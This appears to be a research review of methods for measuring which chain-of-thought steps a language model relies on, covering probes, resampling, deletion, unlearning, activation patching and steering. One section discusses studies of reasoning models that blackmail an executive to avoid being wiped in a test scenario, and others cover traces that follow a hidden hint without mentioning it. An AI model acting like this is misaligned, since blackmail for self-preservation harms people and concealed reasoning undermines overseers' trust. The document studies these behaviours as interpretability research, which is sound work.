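- Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt to see what the model makes of it, agreed on about 75% of steps. Nearly all the disagreements were cases where Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not.
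- Removing the part of the activations that points towards the answer token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases.

The third check is weaker than it looks because the researchers reported only the strongest effect from four intervention strengths, with 20 to 60 examples per setting. Suppressing the answer token close to the output would also be expected to make that answer less likely anyway. The second check suggests that the proxy rarely gives false positives but may miss a commitment on about a quarter of steps, so the 61.9% figure could have a large error.

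The figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated yes-or-no signals, each positive half the time, would agree on 50% of steps. The proxy tracks only the correct answer, so a model committed to a wrong one counts as uncommitted, and the step counts as aligned if the correct answer hasn't appeared in the text. The paper's threshold test gives about 56% for eight of the models, but their main results average 63%.

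Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, in which the model continues to write after settling on an answer. But the criterion requires only a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the proxy, so a proxy stuck near zero after the model has written the answer would also qualify. By their estimate, about 85% of these events came from traces in which the proxy did not reach the answer two or more steps before the text did. The study is good evidence that the logit lens and the text often disagree, but much weaker evidence that the model usually settles on an answer before writing it.

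### Sampling instead of activations

In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) looked for the point where the answer is settled using only the model's outputs. They took the first 10% of a trace, then 20%, and so on, and sampled eight rollouts from each point. For models in thinking mode, they counted the answer as recoverable once at least six of the eight rollouts were correct. On MATH-500, two Qwen3 models reached this threshold after an average of 25% to 27% of the trace.

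Forced answers gave very different results. With 10% of the trace from Qwen3-32B, rollouts recovered the answer but a forced answer failed on 208 of 500 problems. One of these problems asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight rollouts reached −50, while the forced answer was 50.

Wang and Zhu interpret this as the model knowing an answer that it cannot yet state. A simpler explanation is that the rollouts let the model finish the calculation. In the bicycle trace, 90% of rollouts started after step 1 end in 25, but the forced answer is unlikely to be 25 until step 3. Sampling therefore identifies when the outcome becomes predictable, which is often before forced answers show that the answer is available.

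A control experiment supports this. On MATH-500, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts came within 2 percentage points of the method's accuracy, so the first part of the trace added little. It mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, where fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points lower.

The paper reports that the method avoids 70% to 78% of the original trace and raises accuracy by 1 to 5 points. But on MATH-500 the rollouts were about 1.05 times as long as the text they replaced, so even if run in parallel they would take roughly as long as finishing the trace. The total number of tokens rises three- to fivefold.

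The accuracy gain is uncertain too. The paper lists the method as needing no correct answers, but its formula for deciding when to stop counts correct rollouts, which a deployed system could not do. If the experiments followed the formula, the method would have stopped early only when most rollouts were correct, so some improvement would have been automatic.

### What a probe adds

The closest alternative to a probe is a forced answer, which requires only a few new tokens and no access to activations. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes two such methods. Dynasor prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning when consecutive answers agree. DEER prompts for an answer at words such as "Wait" and stops when the model's confidence is high.

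The probe doesn't seem to be more accurate than the forced answer for the largest model, DeepSeek-R1. When the two disagreed early in its MMLU traces, the forced answer was right more often. The probe did better on the smaller distilled models. Boppana and colleagues suggest that interrupting a small model puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which a probe avoids because it doesn't interrupt the trace. The probe was also trained on many finished traces, while the forced answer involved no training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interruption.

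Labels for this kind of probe can take much less compute to produce than labels for importance. Boppana and colleagues needed no deletions or rollouts to train their probe, because every finished trace contains the model's final choice. Scalena and colleagues needed forced answers for their labels, so their probe may reproduce any errors that the forcing introduces.

The probe from Scalena and colleagues tries to predict whether the current answer will last, which a single forced answer cannot do directly. In the bicycle problem, a forced answer of 32 looks the same whether or not the model is about to correct it. If the activations distinguish these cases, the probe offers more than a lower-compute reading of the current answer. Scalena and colleagues compared the probe with fixed stopping points but not with rules based on the confidence or stability of forced answers, so it is still unclear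 how much of its success depends on the activations.

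## Whether measured importance is the same as reliance

An importance probe can do no better than its labels. Even a probe that predicted every label perfectly would show what a model relied on only if the labels did. Researchers get the labels by changing a step and checking the answer. To get from there to reliance, the model's actual use of the step in the run that happened, they need one of two arguments:

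- Changing the step changed the answer. If the model had not relied on the step, the change would have made no difference. So the model relied on it.
- Changing the step left the answer intact. If the model had relied on the step, the change would have made a difference. So the model did not rely on it.

In each argument, the first sentence is an observation and the second is an assumption. The first argument's assumption fails if the change does more than remove the step's contribution. The second argument's assumption fails if something else in the text or the model can serve the same function as the step.

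### Two steps with the same number

Suppose the bicycle trace states the remaining 400 dollars twice, once when the model subtracts and again just before it divides by 16. If a researcher deletes either sentence, the model can take the number from the other and still answer 25. By the second argument, it relied on neither. But if the researcher deletes both, the model might well fail to reach 25, which suggests that it relied on at least one.

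Philosophers have the same problem with causes in general. On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two people each throw a stone at a bottle. Philosophers call it overdetermination if both stones hit at once and either would have been enough to break the bottle, and preemption if one stone breaks it just before the other arrives. In both cases the bottle would have broken even if only one person had thrown, no matter which, but in preemption it is obvious which stone broke it.

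David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. He later proposed a "fairly radical revision" because of doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many philosophers, though not Lewis, also count overdetermination as a counterexample, and finds none of the attempted solutions "entirely satisfactory".

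Both situations can occur in a trace. When the model divides, it might draw on both sentences, or it might draw only on the nearer one and keep the other as an unused backup. Deleting one sentence at a time gives the same result in both cases.

### Single steps and sets of steps

Nikankin and colleagues encountered this redundancy when they intervened on single steps in four ways and rarely changed the answer. This is not surprising for two of the interventions, which keep at least part of the step's content. Paraphrasing preserves the content, while averaging the step's activations over ten other traces preserves the sentence's meaning but blurs what the model had computed about it from this particular trace. Deleting the step or replacing it with filler removes the content altogether, but these interventions also rarely changed the answer.

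The models usually failed these problems without any reasoning, so they must have been using something in the text. Taken at face value, the second argument would imply that they relied on almost none of their steps. Redundancy among the steps explains the results much better than the models generally ignoring the text.

This is why Nikankin and colleagues judge sets of steps instead. They chose deletion over substitution because replacing many steps at once would require another model to write the replacements, and the new text might then cause any change in the answer. Judging sets solves part of the problem, because once one copy of the 400 has been deleted, the search can't delete the other without losing the answer, assuming the model can't easily redo the subtraction.

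However, the order of deletion determines which copy remains, so the label "important" may go to the one the model didn't use. The opposite mistake, labeling a copy the model used as "removable", is less likely because only steps with little gradient influence get that label. Such a copy would more likely end up with no label.

Deleting steps in combination could at least identify the backups. If deleting either of two steps alone is harmless but deleting both loses the answer, each can stand in for the other. A trace of 96 steps contains 4,560 pairs, and testing each pair takes only a few short completions. If a number appears in three steps, finding the backups would require testing triples, of which there are 142,880.

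Even this wouldn't show which copy the model read. Maudlin (2004) lists several ways philosophers have tried to rescue the counterfactual theory from backup causes, and two of them suggest experiments on traces. One is to describe the effect more finely, since the second stone would have broken the bottle slightly later and in a slightly different way. For a trace, this means looking at later activations as well as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues measured how far each single-step intervention moved the activations of later steps. Deletion and filler generally moved them further than paraphrasing or averaging, but the differences did not correspond to any clear types of step. A measure this fine will also count every step as a cause, because almost any edit will move the activations a little.

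The other approach is to compare the actual case with an otherwise identical one that lacks the backup. A researcher could block the model's attention to the first 400 and look at its activations as it divides. If the activations hardly change, the model was probably already using the second copy. If they change a lot but the answer does not, the model was probably using the first and has switched. This would be closer to a test of reliance than any comparison of final answers, but it would still need a threshold for "a lot".

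### Results the model has already computed

Some steps may only write down a result that the model has already computed internally. In the bicycle trace, for example, the model might have divided 400 by 16 in its activations by the end of step 3, before writing "400 ÷ 16 = 25". Deleting that line would then leave the final answer unchanged, because the model could compute the result again. This would show that the line was unnecessary, but later steps in the original trace may still have copied the 25 from it.

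Replacing the 25 with 30 could give the opposite result. If the model uses the written number and answers 30, it relied on the line according to the first argument. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object to tests that insert mistakes because the model may follow the mistake instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used. Deleting and corrupting the same line can therefore give different results even when both experiments work as intended.

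They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, or match between a model's written explanation and the reasoning behind its answer. An explanation is contextually faithful if the answer depends on the written text. It is parametrically faithful if it matches the knowledge in the model's weights that produces the answer. Editing the text can test only the first, because the model can retrieve deleted information from its weights. To test the second, Tutek and colleagues edit the weights:

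1. The model writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. For one sentence at a time, they train the model for five rounds to make the sentence's content words less likely. They update only one matrix in each layer, in a part of the network where earlier research suggests that models store facts.
3. They ask the altered model the same question and have it answer at once, with no chain of thought. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as faithful.

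The experiments covered four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Depending on the model and dataset, unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. Inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer in 16% to 65% of cases. Unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so editing the text may miss some steps whose content the model uses.

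Unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers tested the altered models on other questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points, and 94.8% to 99.5% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same. But a chain had about five sentences, and unlearning any of them could change the answer by accident. For LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 4.3% of other answers changed per unlearned sentence. If these changes were independent, about 20% of unrelated answers would change at least once over five sentences, compared with the 31% reported for the target questions. The gap is much wider in most other settings, so accidental damage probably explains only a small part of the overall result.

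Tutek and colleagues found that stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.94), which they take as a sign that the reasoning chains are generally faithful. But the same pattern would appear if stronger unlearning did more general damage to the model. In a separate study, people rated how well each sentence supported the model's answer, and these ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the sentence.

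When unlearning doesn't change the answer, Tutek and colleagues say that the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had redundant routes to the answer, or the explanation may really have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

Unlearning also measures something different from the removal search. The altered model answers without a chain of thought, so the result can't depend on whether it reads the written step. To make it plausible that the chain and the direct answer share the same reasoning, Tutek and colleagues use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. Nikankin and colleagues keep only questions that the model usually gets wrong without its chain. The two methods therefore apply to almost entirely different questions, and unlearning provides little evidence about the long mathematical traces behind the importance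 probes. Tutek and colleagues also chose factual questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared unlearning with a simple test of contextual faithfulness that replaces the whole chain with three dots. They gave models a hint towards a wrong or different option and examined chains that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning a step changed the answer for at least half of the chains they could test, on every task and with every kind of hint. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse, with higher rates on the three-dot test and lower rates on unlearning. They conclude that no single measure captures faithfulness.

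Some of this disagreement follows from the design. The unlearning test only includes cases where the model gives the same answer without its chain, and in those cases replacing the chain with dots will seldom change the answer. A chain that passes the three-dot test will therefore usually not qualify for the unlearning test.

### Steps that only set the route

A step can change the answer even if the model doesn't use the step's content. Suppose the model begins the bicycle problem with "I should be careful with this one." It then lists every amount in the question and includes the gifts. Without the remark, it would often have left them out and divided 500 by 16. No later step refers to the remark, and the arithmetic doesn't need it. The remark's resampling importance would still be high, because it made the model more likely to solve the problem correctly.

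The first argument implies that the model relied on the remark, and in one sense it did, but the remark isn't a reason for the answer 25 in the way the subtraction is. Bogdan and colleagues use resampling partly to separate sentences that start a computation from those that carry out one the earlier text has already made inevitable. A high score therefore shows that a step affected what the model did next, but not that the model used the step's content.

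The choice of route can also make no difference to the answer, which philosophers call a switch. In the usual example, someone at a junction sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and both tracks lead to the same station. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list switches among the cases that trouble counterfactual accounts. A model faces a switch when it chooses between two methods that would both give 25. Every later calculation follows from its choice, but resampling gives the choice no importance because the other method would have worked too.

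Influence can also be spread over so many steps that none stands out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a DeepSeek model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the trace's first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

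As they copied more of the trace, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had evidently affected many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" was 30% less common across the hinted traces. If 40 sentences each raised the probability of the hinted answer by one percentage point, the text would raise it by 40 points, but no sentence would reach the 0.1 threshold that Du and colleagues use for a consequential step. Applying the second argument to one sentence at a time would then suggest that the model relied on none of them. Small effects like these could also explain why Du and colleagues found far fewer consequential steps when the prompt included an expert's opinion.

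### Text the model would not have written

An edited trace may be text that the model would never produce, and the model's response may then depend more on the strangeness of the text than on the step. Measured importance may be too high if the model fails because the remaining sentences no longer make sense together, or too low if it detects and repairs the problem.

The attainability condition in the removal search limits the first problem by rejecting deletions that leave very unlikely text. But it also changes what "important" means, since the search keeps a step if deleting it would lose the answer or make the text too unnatural. When Nikankin and colleagues varied the attainability threshold, the core was about the same size at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 but grew at 0.99, and they say the extra steps are there only to keep the text natural. At their chosen threshold of 0.8, probably few steps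 are labeled important only because deleting them would make the text unnatural.

Macar and colleagues tested the second problem with traces in which a model was considering blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning.

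The first three kinds of sentence had average effects close to zero. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. In the blackmail traces, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones had no apparent effect on the text just after them. Sentences the same model wrote in other contexts were no more effective than handwritten ones, so the effect seems to depend on whether the sentence fits the trace. The researchers matched the sentences only by approximate meaning, so the resampled ones may also have been more specific.

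A null result from an artificial edit is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the edit. The chat model in Jia and Mu's experiments often continued as if an altered step weren't there, but it may still have relied on the original step.

### Removing an idea until it stays gone

Resampling produces natural text, but the model can bring back the idea that the researcher removed. If it writes "I must avoid being shut down" two sentences later than before, the researcher is comparing two traces that both contain the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly. They cut the trace before the target sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for a sentence with a similar meaning. If they find one, they cut the trace there and resample again. They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears. A sentence's resilience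 is the number of rounds before the idea stops returning.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario that Anthropic researchers published earlier in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Company emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 such blackmail traces from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

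Some of these traces contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival," which a reader would naturally take as the motive. These statements had the lowest resilience of any sentence type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was also tiny, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, that is a change of only 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. Ordinary counterfactual importance, which allows the idea to return, had differed little between sentence types.

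The method itself partly creates the contrast between self-preservation and planning sentences. Blackmail requires a plan like "threaten to expose his affair unless he cancels the wipe", so a continuation without one will rarely end in blackmail, but a continuation can easily end in blackmail without any statement about survival. The very low figures for self-preservation also need some care, because with 100 rollouts on each side and even odds, sampling error alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01. The published averages must therefore pool many rollouts or come largely from points where the outcome hardly varied and no sentence could have had much effect.

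Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements work more as rationalisations after the fact than as causes of the decision. They call the result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt in every resample, so a model could represent the threat in its activations and act on it without writing the motive down, just as it could compute 25 before writing it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the written statements made little difference, but much weaker evidence about whether the motive did.

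The same project also shows that a sentence can reliably precede a decision without having much effect on it. When Qwen3-8B evaluated job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

### Which measure comes closest

The best measure depends on which kind of use is in question:

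| Question | Closest measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which step turned the model towards this answer? | Advantage or resampling importance, with repeated resampling if the idea can return | Whether the model used the step's content or only took a different route |
| Which written results does the answer need? | Removal of sets of steps | Which copy the model used, if there are several |
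| Does the answer draw on the knowledge that a step states? | Unlearning | Whether the model read the step, and what happens on problems that it can't solve directly |
| Which of two copies did the model read? | Blocking attention to each copy and comparing later activations | How large a change in activations counts as use |

Of the measures researchers have used to label data for probes, removing sets of steps comes closest to showing whether a model uses a step's content in a long mathematical trace. It can identify a calculation that the answer needs even if the model was certain to write it, in which case the calculation's measured advantage is zero. Repeated resampling is better for decisions, such as whether to blackmail someone, because what matters there is whether the model would have acted differently without the thought.

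A changed answer is generally more informative than an unchanged one. If removing an idea in natural text changes the answer, the idea almost certainly had some effect, even if only on how the model reached the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used a copy of the idea, recomputed the result or ignored the edit. A high score from a probe trained on removal labels is therefore moderate evidence that the answer depended on something in that step, while a low score is only weak evidence that it didn't.

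## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even with perfect labels, a probe shows only that a researcher can read a step's importance from the activations. The model may never use that information. Activations contain information that the later computation doesn't need. At the step "400 ÷ 16 = 25" in the bicycle trace, a probe could probably learn to detect whether the buyer is called Chandler or Maria, but the name has no effect on the division. A probe is trained only to predict the label, regardless of what the model's later layers do with the activations.

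A stronger test removes the information and checks whether the model behaves differently, a method called amnesic probing. For a linear probe with weights w, the simplest version replaces each activation vector x with

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w

Removing the probe's direction from the activation vector sets the probe's weighted sum to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The same information may still be readable in another direction, so researchers train a new probe and repeat the removal until no linear probe does better than chance. If the model then behaves as before, it probably wasn't using the information in that form. If its behaviour changes, they still have to check that removing the same number of random directions changes it less.

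### Readable information with little effect

Arithmetic problems let researchers compare what a probe reads with what the model uses. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", for which the model writes out B = 5 and then A = 6. They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value. The training and test problems shared no arithmetic expressions.

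Before Qwen2.5-7B started its chain of thought, the best probe for the value of B was right 50.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing a digit. Once the chain had started, the best probes for A and B were right at least 97% of the time.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied activations from a problem with different numbers into the run on the original problem, for one equation and four layers at a time. If the model gave the second problem's answer, the copied activations must have affected its output. Copying from the chain of thought had a strong effect. Copying from "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value that Qwen2.5-7B later wrote for B, although a probe could read that value from the equation's activations half the time. Some other model families showed a weak effect.

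This is better evidence that the model doesn't use the information than a deletion that had no effect would be, because the copied activations encoded a different value and the model did not adopt it. However, the other layers still contained the original information. This limitation would matter more for step importance, since every layer seems to carry that signal.

Patching also helps identify which copy of a repeated result the model used. Kudo and colleagues found that the model took a number from the most recent equation that stated it. If the remaining 400 dollars appears twice in the bicycle trace, the model is more likely to have used the second copy, at least if it processes ordinary prose like the short, rigid problems in their study.

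Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared probe accuracy with dependence on the text across three models. They put an error into one step, deleted the steps after it, and measured the model's preference for the correct answer. This preference, M, is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one. Their measure of dependence is the percentage by which it falls:

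NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_altered) / |M_clean|

A value of 100 means the preference disappears, and a negative value means the altered text makes the model more confident in the correct answer. Both margins are also divided by a constant for each model, meant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the ratio.

One of their tasks, PrOntoQA, uses logic puzzles about invented categories ("every wumpus is a zumpus"). The probes predicted whether the final answer was true or false:

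| Model | Probe accuracy | Fall in preference (NLDD) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.7% | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.7% | −52.5 |

The answer was about equally readable in all three models, but their dependence on the written steps differed greatly. (The paper's text swaps the figures for DeepSeek and Llama, but its tables consistently give the ones above.) However, the nearly identical accuracies might mean that one answer was much more common and the probes mostly guessed it. Also, because the later steps were deleted, NLDD combines the effect of the error with the effect of losing those steps.

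The researchers describe an even sharper contrast in a bracket-matching task. A probe could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations 82.0% of the time, but the model got 0.0% of the answers right. They take this as a sign that the model had the relevant information and failed to use it. But the correct answer is the type of bracket to close next, which the number of open brackets doesn't determine. The written steps also state the number ("stack depth is 2"), and the probe reads activations at the end of each step, so it may only be detecting what was just written. A score of exactly zero is suspicious too, because guessing among a few types of bracket should sometimes succeed. Differently formatted answers could explain it.

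Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain, after which further steps have little or negative effect, but their table is less consistent. On PrOntoQA, the horizon for both Llama and DeepSeek is the last of 16 steps, so no steps come after it. They also find that the similarity between activations in the original and altered runs stays fairly stable after the horizon, even where the effect on the answer drops. Here again, measuring the activations alone would not have shown how much the text mattered.

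### The argument from decodability

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* argues in the opposite direction, concluding from a probe's success that importance metrics are probably not measurement artefacts.

This follows only if an artefact would be hard to decode, but a measurement error that depends systematically on the text can be very easy to decode. For example, a faulty procedure might label every step containing an equals sign as important. A probe would predict those labels almost perfectly, whether or not the model used any of the steps. Resampling could produce a less obvious error, because it uses an embedding model to determine which replacement sentences count as different. If the embedding model tends to treat short formulas as different when they mean the same thing, their importance scores will contain a consistent error, which a probe can learn to predict from the formula.

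How much a successful probe should change someone's mind depends on how often probes succeed on artefacts:

odds after = odds before × P(probe succeeds | real property) / P(probe succeeds | artefact)

Suppose someone thinks a property is equally likely to be real or an artefact, and expects a probe to succeed 95% of the time if it is real. If probes succeed on only 10% of artefacts, a successful probe raises the probability that the property is real from 50% to 90%. If they succeed on 80% of artefacts, the probability rises only to 54%. Jia and Mu's experiment suggests that the second case can be closer to the truth, since their probe did much better on the faulty keyword labels than on the corrected ones.

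A successful probe shows that the labels aren't pure noise. But it can't rule out an artefact, even alongside a control with random labels like Nikankin and colleagues', because random labels, unlike an artefact, have no relation to the text.

### Two explanations for early prediction

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models encode a step's importance before writing the steps that will depend on it. There are two ways in which a probe could make this early prediction:

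- The model marks the step for later use, and later tokens rely on the mark to find it or to decide how much weight to give it.
- The step is of a kind that later steps usually need, such as the first calculation of a quantity, and the probe has learned to recognise that kind.

On the second explanation, the model divides 400 by 16 because the problem calls for the remaining amount, and it doesn't need to have labelled that amount as important. The probe would still usually be right that the model will rely on the amount, but the model wouldn't use that prediction when choosing its next step.

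The explanations can overlap. A feature meaning "this is a new result" could help the probe and also attract attention from later tokens. What separates them is what happens when a researcher changes the signal that the probe reads and leaves the step's text alone:

| Change | If the model uses the signal | If the probe only recognises the kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the signal at an important step | Later steps depend on the step less | The probe's score falls, but later steps are unaffected |
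| Strengthen the signal at a removable step | Later steps depend on the step more | The probe's score rises, but later steps are unaffected |
| Strengthen the signal at one of two copies of a number | The model takes the number from that copy more often | The choice of copy is unaffected |

A simpler test doesn't require changing the activations. A researcher could keep the bicycle story and the step "50 + 35 + 15 = 100" but ask how much Chandler earns from his paper route in ten weeks, which makes the sum irrelevant. If the probe's score stays high, the probe is probably detecting a kind of sentence. If the score falls, the activations reflect the step's relevance to the question, but the model might still not use that information.

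Kudo and colleagues' results provide limited evidence on this question. Some of their problems include a variable, C, that the answer doesn't need. While Qwen2.5-7B was reading the question, probes could read the value of C 43.7% of the time and the value of B, which the answer does need, 47.7% of the time. This small gap gives little sign that the model had picked out the useful variable in advance. The gap became large only during the chain of thought, where the model wrote out B and never mentioned C. But these probes read the variables' values, so they could have missed some other way the model marked B as important. According to Kudo and colleagues, earlier research found that a model can anticipate which variables it will need, but did not test whether this affects what the model does.

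### Steering a model towards or away from a step

The most direct evidence for a usable signal comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues, who report in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) that they can change how much a model relies on a step. They give each step a True Thinking Score, which measures its causal contribution to the model's answer, and call steps with little effect "decorative". Traces from models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters often contained both decorative steps and steps that influenced the answer. More than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 0.005 or lower.

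Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance. This is more convincing than the individual scores, because a step can seem unimportant on its own when another step can replace it. If the low-scoring steps had only seemed unimportant because they could replace each other, removing them together should have reduced performance more.

For the steering experiment, Zhao and colleagues identified what they call the TrueThinking direction in the model's activations. Adding it to the activations at a step made the model rely on that step more, and steering the opposite way made the model disengage from the step. Both effects are hard to explain if the direction only correlates with importance and the model doesn't use it, so they favour the first explanation.

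Steering shows what a signal can do when a researcher imposes it, but the model may not normally vary along that direction enough to make a difference. Adding a vector might also make the model attend more to any text at that position, even an irrelevant sentence. Steering would then still control reliance, but it wouldn't show that the model had identified the step as important. The direction is also tied to the True Thinking Score, and a probe trained on removal labels may read something else.

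Self-checks are one of the main applications. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* describes a test that randomly replaces the numbers in the steps before a self-check and then prompts the model again. A model that relies on the check should still be able to reach the correct answer. The paper concludes that the model does not rely on some self-checks, and that steering can force it to reason over them.

However, the test gives the model a trace that contradicts itself. Suppose the amount Chandler needs in the bicycle trace is changed to 300 dollars, while the check is still 16 × 25 = 400. A model that follows the altered number has ignored the check in this trace, but it may have used the check in the original, where the numbers agreed, if only to decide that it could stop.

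### Disabling attention heads

If a model marks steps for later use, it makes sense to look for the effect in its attention heads, through which later tokens get information from earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues' receiver heads, which focus on a few sentences throughout a trace, seem good candidates. Disabling them lowered accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the model had stopped using the important sentences in particular.

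An informal follow-up disabled 20 receiver heads in two distilled DeepSeek models and measured counterfactual importance again on a single mathematics problem. Plans became more important and calculations less so. If the models used their plans mainly through these heads, plans should have become less important. Disabling 20 random heads lowered the importance scores of most sentence types.

This is too little data to count against the idea. With 12 rollouts, the standard error on a difference between two probabilities near one half is about 0.20, and counterfactual importance further splits the rollouts by whether the replacement sentence is similar or different. The experiment also didn't use a probe, so it doesn't show whether receiver heads respond to the signal that an importance probe reads.

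### Copying a state into a direct answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) most clearly contrasts reading a property with using it to change behaviour. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to answer directly. They then copied the activations of one token at a time from the chain into the last position of the direct prompt. They labelled the copied activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's tokens and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

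A linear probe could tell the two apart on questions it had not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Recovering activations from different questions must therefore have something in common. The researchers next tried to use the difference. For each question, they averaged the recovering activations (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻), and calculated a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

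Before the model answered, they rotated the activations at the end of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping their length the same.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The high accuracy with a question's own direction comes partly from how the direction was built. The researchers tested every token in the chain, often around 200, and used the correct answer to choose which ones to average. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, this selects activations that make the model answer yes, so the direction may encode little more than the answer. That can't fully explain the arithmetic results, because Llama wrote out short calculations after the rotation. But using the correct answer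 to choose tokens means the 85% can't be fairly compared with an ordinary chain of thought.

It would also explain why the average direction didn't help. In a task where half the answers are yes and half are no, directions that carry the answers would largely cancel out when averaged. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt, and that didn't change accuracy either.

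A probe could read a pattern shared across questions, but the shared direction built from the same activations did not improve the answers. The rotation may have hidden some benefit because it replaced the activations' whole direction, including any information about the particular question. The experiment also shows only what a state can do in a different run, not what it did in the chain it came from.

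### Reading the probe's weights

Another approach is to examine the probe's weights to find out what it has learned. Nikankin and colleagues applied the logit lens to a linear probe's weights, one layer at a time, and found no meaningful pattern. The words most strongly associated with one layer's weights included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon".

The last layer they printed may be a slight exception, because six of the ten words at one end of the scale are three-digit numbers. The probe might partly be detecting steps that contain a calculation, or that a number is likely to follow. That would fit the second explanation for early prediction, but the evidence is only one list from one layer.

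The lack of a pattern is only weak evidence that the model uses no such signal. The logit lens translates a direction into its effect on the next word, and an internal mark of importance need not resemble a word. The weights of a linear probe can also mislead. If one number in the activations equals importance plus some noise, and a second equals the same noise alone, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. It therefore gives both equally large weights, although the second contains no information about importance. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from averages instead of probe weights.

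### Changing the probed signal

None of these experiments changes the signal the importance probe reads from a step and measures whether later steps then depend less on that step. Nikankin and colleagues came fairly close when they replaced a step's activations with averages from other traces. This should weaken the signal, but the answer rarely changed even when they deleted the step, so the test could not have detected a loss of dependence.

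A better experiment would start with a step that the model demonstrably follows. In the bicycle trace, a researcher could change the third step to "500 − 100 = 300" and see what the model does next. It might follow the text and divide 300 by 16, or notice the error and divide 400. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on removal labels from other problems, and calculate the average difference between the activations of important and removable steps.
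2. Let the model continue from the altered step many times, and record how often it uses 300.
3. Repeat this while shifting the step's activations towards those of removable steps, at every token of the step and in every layer.
4. Check with a separate probe that the number 300 is still as readable as before, since a model can't follow a number that the shift has erased.
5. Repeat the third stage with random shifts of the same size.

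Suppose the model uses 300 in 60% of runs without a shift, 58% with a random shift and 25% with the importance shift, and recovers the 400 in the rest. That would be good evidence that the model uses the probed signal, or something closely tied to it, to decide how far to trust or use a step. If its output became incoherent instead, the shift would just have damaged the model.

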